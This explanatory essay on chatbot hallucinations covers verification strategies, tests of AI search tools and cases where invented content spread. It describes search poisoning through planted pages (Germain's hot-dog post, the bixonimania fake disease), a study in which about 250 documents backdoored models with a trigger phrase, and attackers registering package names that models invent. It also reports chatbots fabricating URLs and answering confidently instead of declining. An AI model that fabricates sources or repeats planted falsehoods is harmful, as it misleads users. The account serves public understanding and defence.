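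This may be why people say they check more than they do. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. In the 2023 medical experiment, people said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds of answers, but they had clicked a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources.

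### What a reader can check, from cheap to expensive

Readers can't check everything, so it makes sense to start with the claims they intend to repeat or act on. The quickest check is to read the answer for contradictions, which takes a few seconds. "Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models" found that people treat inconsistencies in an explanation as a warning. This check misses any invention that is internally consistent, including the 27%.

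Asking the same question again in a new conversation takes perhaps a minute. Details that change between answers are suspect, as Agrawal and colleagues found with authors' names. A thing is also suspect if the chatbot denies that it exists when the question no longer assumes it does. But a chatbot can also repeat the same false answer. The *Prospect* columnist asked ChatGPT for his own biography many times, and it kept adding degrees he didn't have, usually a master's from Harvard. He had taught at Harvard, and published biographies tend to be about people with impressive degrees, so the same mistake was likely every time.

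Any new chatbot is worth testing once on a subject one knows thoroughly, to get a sense of how its inventions read. The test can't establish that its answers on unfamiliar subjects are true.

For claims that matter, Illingworth asks the chatbot for the original source and the exact sentence that supports each claim, and tells it to mark anything it can't source as unverified. This also takes about a minute. He warns that the chatbot can invent both the source and the quotation, so the user still has to look them up.

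Opening the source takes about two more minutes. A reader who can't find it through the link can search for the exact title and check that the authors, year and publication match. This catches most invented references, but it can make a real work look invented if no large index covers it. It also misses claims that a real source doesn't support, unless the reader looks for the supporting sentence on the page. Illingworth says that invented references have almost stopped turning up in his own use, and that his usual problem is now summaries that overstate their sources, for example by turning a correlation into a cause.

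To catch that, a reader has to spend the ten minutes reading the text around the sentence. Even careful reading can only show what the source claims. The source may be wrong, and a reader new to the subject may not know what it leaves out.

The most demanding check is to ask someone in a position to know, such as a librarian, the supposed author or the owner of the village hotel, which can take days and uses somebody else's time. It is often the only check available for a place or event with little trace online. Even then, it's better to ask for a record than for an opinion. *The Guardian*'s journalist found the invented article believable, but a search of the archive showed that nobody had written it.

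## What web search fixes, and how inventions return as sources

A chatbot with web search can do some of this checking itself before it answers. A date that appears once in the training text, or not at all, may be easy to find online. Google found that Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time. When the AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews, which combine Gemini 3 with Google's search results, 9% of the answers were wrong. Both figures appear in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. If the two tests are comparable, search removed about two thirds of the errors.

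Search can also introduce errors, because the answer depends on what people or other chatbots have published. If somebody posts a chatbot's invention online, later searches can find it.

### What happens between the question and the answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search who the first Eel King of Little Tarrow was. The model writes a query, perhaps "first Eel King Little Tarrow", and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The model or the software around it picks a few pages, their text is added to the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

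The query repeats the question's false assumption, so a page that lists the village's actual customs may rank below one about carnival kings elsewhere. The search may also miss the parish newsletter, either because it exists only on paper or because its website blocks the chatbot's crawler, the program that collects pages.

When a user asks about something that doesn't exist, the most useful search result would be an empty one. It would give the model evidence that the thing may not exist, and developers can train models to abstain in that situation. But search engines seldom return nothing, because they also look for pages that match only some of the words. Willison's made-up saying about a swan and a hurricane brought up articles on "black swan" events. A few pages like these give a model enough material for a plausible paragraph. Even an empty result doesn't guarantee that the model will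 abstain. Google explained Android Authority's invented phrases on pages that reported no results for the exact words.

A chatbot's choice of pages matters most when few pages cover the topic. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC technology podcast, spent 20 minutes writing a blog post that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes Germain's account that in less than 24 hours, AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not.

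Google's spokesperson replied that most such examples are searches people wouldn't do. That is true of hot dogs and journalists, but Germain's post succeeded because no other page covered the subject, and many village fairs have just as little coverage. A false page about a famous subject competes with hundreds of accurate ones, but a chatbot can still repeat it. DuckDuckGo's chatbot, for example, told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces that answer to an invented story on Reddit.

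The model can also receive the right page and still write the wrong answer. Someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organization's website, which lists Ma among its 165 inductees, but said there was no record of his induction. Late in 2025, a data analyst in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview said there were no credible reports of his death, and a headline about his death appeared directly below. Because search-based answers can be wrong about facts this well documented, a "no record" reply is weak evidence that an obscure fair doesn't exist.

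### Three tests of AI search

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The team chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, which made 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts that, when searched on Google, returned the original article in the first three results.

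Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* found that the AI search tools it tested answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more articles right than the free ones, but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

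Finding the source of an excerpt is like answering a niche question in that usually only one original page has the answer. A person would paste the excerpt into a search engine, but a chatbot may instead search for its subject and find other articles on the same events. That would help explain why DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source.

Many tools also invented web addresses. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the article correctly. A tool that copied links from its search results would rarely make this mistake, so Grok 3 was probably writing the addresses token by token, as ChatGPT did with Street's air-fryer recipes.

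Some publishers in the test had blocked the tools' crawlers, so nobody could expect a perfect score. The Tow Center counted wrong answers as failures because the tools could have declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler, so how readily a tool declines doesn't depend only on what it can find. The test ran each query once, and *Columbia Journalism Review* cautions that another run would probably give different answers.

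For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested four assistants on ordinary questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions in 14 languages. Journalists judged 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion. The table gives the share of answers with at least one significant problem.

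| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support, missing sources and unverifiable claims about sources. 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini based its answer on a satirical radio segment without saying it was satire. It also altered a quotation from the segment and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

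Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This may have led to more sourcing problems, because an assistant that found nothing suitable could still try to comply. But people make the same kind of request when they ask for recipes from a favourite website.

The questions covered major news, so they mostly tested how chatbots handle topics with too many pages rather than too few. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake was widely covered, but the figures kept changing.

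On the BBC's own questions, the share of the assistants' answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round of BBC tests to 37%. More frequent refusals can't explain the improvement, because the refusal rate fell from 3% in the first round to 0.5% in the larger study.

Oumi tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times* with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025, when it used Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and 91% in February 2026, when it used Gemini 3. Over the same period, the proportion of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

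The share of all answers that were both right and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44). AI Overviews had become more accurate, but readers could confirm fewer of the answers by following the links. The newer model may have drawn more facts from its training data and selected links less carefully, or it may have combined facts from pages it didn't cite.

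Wrong answers came with links too. An AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. One link led to photographs with no opening date, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987.

Google's objection that SimpleQA's questions don't represent ordinary searches is partly justified, because its designers picked questions that tended to make models fail, as The Deep View points out. Google also says SimpleQA contains errors. The *Times* multiplied the 9% error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate would be right only if every search produced an AI Overview and ordinary searches were as hard as SimpleQA's questions. Oumi also marked the answers with an AI system, which makes mistakes.

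SimpleQA resembles niche use in that its questions cover obscure facts, but its designers could find every answer online. None of the three tests included questions about things that don't exist, or real things with almost no trace on the web. Fan and colleagues came closer with HalluHard, where search sharply reduced bad references, but the cited pages still didn't support many of the claims.

A second search sometimes corrects the first. Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, recommends follow-up questions that make a chatbot sort the evidence, such as "What is the evidence for and against" a claim. In his example, Google's AI Mode first found compelling evidence on both sides about a photograph, then concluded that it was fake. He advises people to keep the chatbot investigating rather than argue with it. This works only if the web contains evidence against the claim, and it probably doesn't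 for a recently invented custom.

### A paper that Claude Shannon never wrote

In July 2023 the information scientist Daniel Griffin asked two chatbots to summarize "A Short History of Searching" (1948), a paper that Claude E. Shannon never wrote. Shannon did publish a famous paper that year, "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", which helped to found information theory. According to Boing Boing, both chatbots summarized the nonexistent paper, and Griffin posted their answers on his blog as examples of false information.

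He warned readers that the answers were untrue and added a fact-check label in a standard format that search engines can read. *Fact check schemas for my Claude Shannon hallucination test page* (danielsgriffin, 2023) preserves the label, dated 5 July, which states the claim that Shannon wrote the work and rates it "False".

At the end of September, Griffin tried the same request in Bing. Bing displayed the chatbots' invention above the search results, where it might otherwise show a fact from Wikipedia. Sims reports in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* that Google's Bard repeated it too. Neither company's answer indicated that the text came from a language model.

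Griffin's page probably ranked so highly because hardly anything else on the web contained that title. Debunking an invention usually means repeating its name, so the debunking may be the best match when someone searches for a thing that doesn't exist. Griffin himself suspected that his links to the chatbots' conversations were the cause. If Bing had indexed those conversations directly, the page it used would not have contained his warnings. A system that extracts one passage from a longer page can also omit the warning.

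Microsoft corrected the answer after Griffin publicized it, and suggested that such errors are more likely on subjects that people have written relatively little about. The Bing result would have looked like independent confirmation to anyone who already had a chatbot's summary of the paper.

### Bixonimania

Griffin contaminated Bing by accident, but Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a false disease on purpose. She had been teaching students where language models get their data and wanted an example they could follow from the first mention to a chatbot's answer. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens.

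In March and April 2024 the name appeared in blog posts on Medium. The team then put two papers on a preprint server. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 26 April and described software that supposedly recognized the condition in photographs. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024) followed on 6 May and described a clinical trial. The disease and the listed authors are fictional, and the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

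Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted papers credible enough to get past a careless reader, but with clues that any attentive one would notice. The first preprint contains the words "this entire paper is made up". The second reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals". The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and the funding is credited to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

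Specialists had further clues. In psychiatry, "-mania" refers to a mental state, but the papers use it for a colour of the eyelids. They put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. The trial also reports results for people with skin types Q to Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI.

However, the plainest admissions are all in the body of the papers, and neither abstract states that the work is invented. The first abstract gives a believable prevalence of 1 in 90,000 and an accuracy of 92%, and the second gives levels of statistical significance. A search system or researcher that reads only the abstracts would miss the mentions of Starfleet and Sideshow Bob. This makes the failure easier to understand, but it is still unsafe for a system to offer medical advice from an abstract alone.

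Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions about bixonimania, and others to descriptions of discoloured eyelids.

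Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots first responded to symptoms with ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. By then, few conditions other than the invented one matched everything she had told them.

The invented disease then appeared in a journal article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The researchers studied 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes and found that those with more severe circles spent more time looking at screens. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited a source for it. The disease suited their argument, which may be why nobody questioned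 it. They could have found the reference themselves or got it from a chatbot. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article in March 2026.

Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal had now mentioned it. That is plausible for a system that ranks journals above preprints, but she gave no comparison of answers from before and after the article. All the apparent evidence still came from one team, so the blog posts, the preprints and the article are not independent sources.

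The hoax lasted about two years. Futurism reports that in 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later described it as a real disease. OpenAI responded that its models had become better at providing accurate medical information. *Nature* published its account of the experiment on 7 April, and the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

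The experiment tested whether chatbots rely on bad sources, not whether they invent diseases unaided. A chatbot that summarizes the preprint accurately is repeating a false source, as AI Overviews did with *Encanto 2*.

Some of the answers could still have been ordinary fabrications, like the explanations of invented terms in Jung and Gonen's tests. Copilot's description of bixonimania as rare and intriguing would fit almost any unfamiliar disease. Gemini's mention of blue light is much stronger evidence that it drew on the planted material, because nothing in the name suggests light or eyes. Asking the chatbots about a second made-up disease that the team never put online would have helped to separate the two explanations.

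### References that gather citations

The two bixonimania preprints also cite nonexistent research, including a 2023 paper on blue-light filters and "Bixonimania Management", supposedly published in the *Journal of Cosmetic Dermatology*. The journal is real, but the team only began to circulate the name in 2024. Anyone who copied the reference list would have added another citation to the nonexistent paper.

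An ordinary invented reference can spread in the same way. An author who accepts one from a chatbot publishes it in a bibliography, and another author copies it without looking for the paper. Academic indexes can make this worse. Google Scholar, for example, creates entries for some works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can have an entry and a citation count. A reader who checks only that a search engine lists the title would take the paper for a real but inaccessible work.

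Sources that can't be found do the most damage when they are a study's evidence. In September 2026 *Cureus* retracted a systematic review of small language models in healthcare after a reader raised concerns. The notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), states that 25 of the 35 studies in the review match no identifiable publication. These 25 were labelled "[Placeholder]" in the review's tables. The authors couldn't identify them either, but wanted to correct the review rather than retract it. The labels could equally have come from an unfinished draft or a chatbot. Either way, anyone who cited the review for its overall findings would have cited a real paper but passed on results from studies that nobody can find.

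Searching for the title exposes most invented references, but here it would have found the review, with the right authors and journal. Only a reader who looked up the studies inside it could have discovered the problem.

### Inventions that people made real

Sometimes people make a chatbot's invention real. Adrian Holovaty runs Soundslice, a website that can turn photographs of sheet music into notation that it plays back. In 2025 he noticed people uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained guitar tablature in plain text. ChatGPT's answers had wrongly described Soundslice as able to play this kind of tablature, so new users were arriving with a false idea of what the site did. Holovaty's company then built the feature, as Willison recounts.

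ChatGPT's answer was false until Soundslice built the feature it described. The feature was a reasonable guess at what a music website might offer, and people evidently wanted it. Soundslice was lucky, since a small company can't build every feature a chatbot invents for it.

The cooking site Smitten Kitchen did something similar by publishing a recipe for zucchini bread that a chatbot had invented. A recipe is easier to make real than most things, because somebody only has to bake it and write down what worked. Attackers also make inventions real when they register the package names that programming models tend to invent, but they do it to harm users rather than help them.

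### Do inventions get into the training data?

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the spread of bixonimania mainly to Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. Her planted pages could well have entered it, but the timing of the first answers suggests that the chatbots found the pages through web search. The blog posts were only weeks old when the chatbots repeated them in April 2024, and developers usually take months to collect data, train a model and release it. Copilot was searching the web when it answered, and she acknowledges that chatbots also use live information.

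Germain's hot-dog ranking is an even clearer case, because chatbots were repeating it within a day, far too soon for a new round of training. Schneier's title nevertheless calls it the poisoning of training data. In the Shannon case, Bing displayed the invention among its search results. These cases are good evidence that inventions return through search, but hardly any evidence that a model has learned one from its training text.

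Many writers have warned that new models will learn from the output of older ones. *Generative artificial intelligence in the publishing industry* quotes Champagne and Shear (2024), who call this a "vicious feedback cycle". Sims mentions the related idea of model collapse, in which repeated training on generated text makes models less accurate. Both are predictions about the quality of models in general, and they don't show that a particular meme or paper passed from one model's answer into another model's weights.

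Invented references can certainly enter training data, since published papers contain many thousands of them and scientific archives are a natural source of training text. But a model may not remember them. If models have trouble retaining a true fact that appears once, they should have as much trouble with a false one. A model will probably retain little of an invented title that appears in a single bibliography, but it is more likely to remember one that dozens of authors copy.

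One experiment suggests that a fairly small number of pages can be enough to affect a model. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added specially written documents to models' training data. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, and the number needed did not grow with the size of the model. But the researchers designed those documents to teach one simple reaction, and they didn't measure how many it would take to teach a false belief about a disease or a village custom.

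Even a weaker trace could do harm if it made a name familiar enough that a model answered instead of refusing, as seemed to happen with Karpathy's name. If the phrase "Eel King of Little Tarrow" appeared on a few web pages, a future model might recognize the phrase, remember nothing else from those pages, and invent new details. Nobody has tested this with an invention that spread from a chatbot.

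Bixonimania would make a good test because researchers know when it first appeared. They could switch off web search and question models whose training data ended before March 2024, between then and spring 2026, and later. They should also ask about made-up diseases that have never been online, to measure how often each model explains any strange name. A model that repeated a specific detail from the preprints without searching, such as the prevalence of 1 in 90,000, would almost certainly have learned it in training, whereas one that called the disease rare might only be guessing. The newest models may recognize the name from the many online articles explaining that bixonimania is a hoax.

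How quickly a company can remove an invention also depends on how it got into the answer. Microsoft could correct Bing's account of Shannon's paper by changing what the search displayed. If a model had learned about the paper during training, deleting Griffin's page would not have changed the model.
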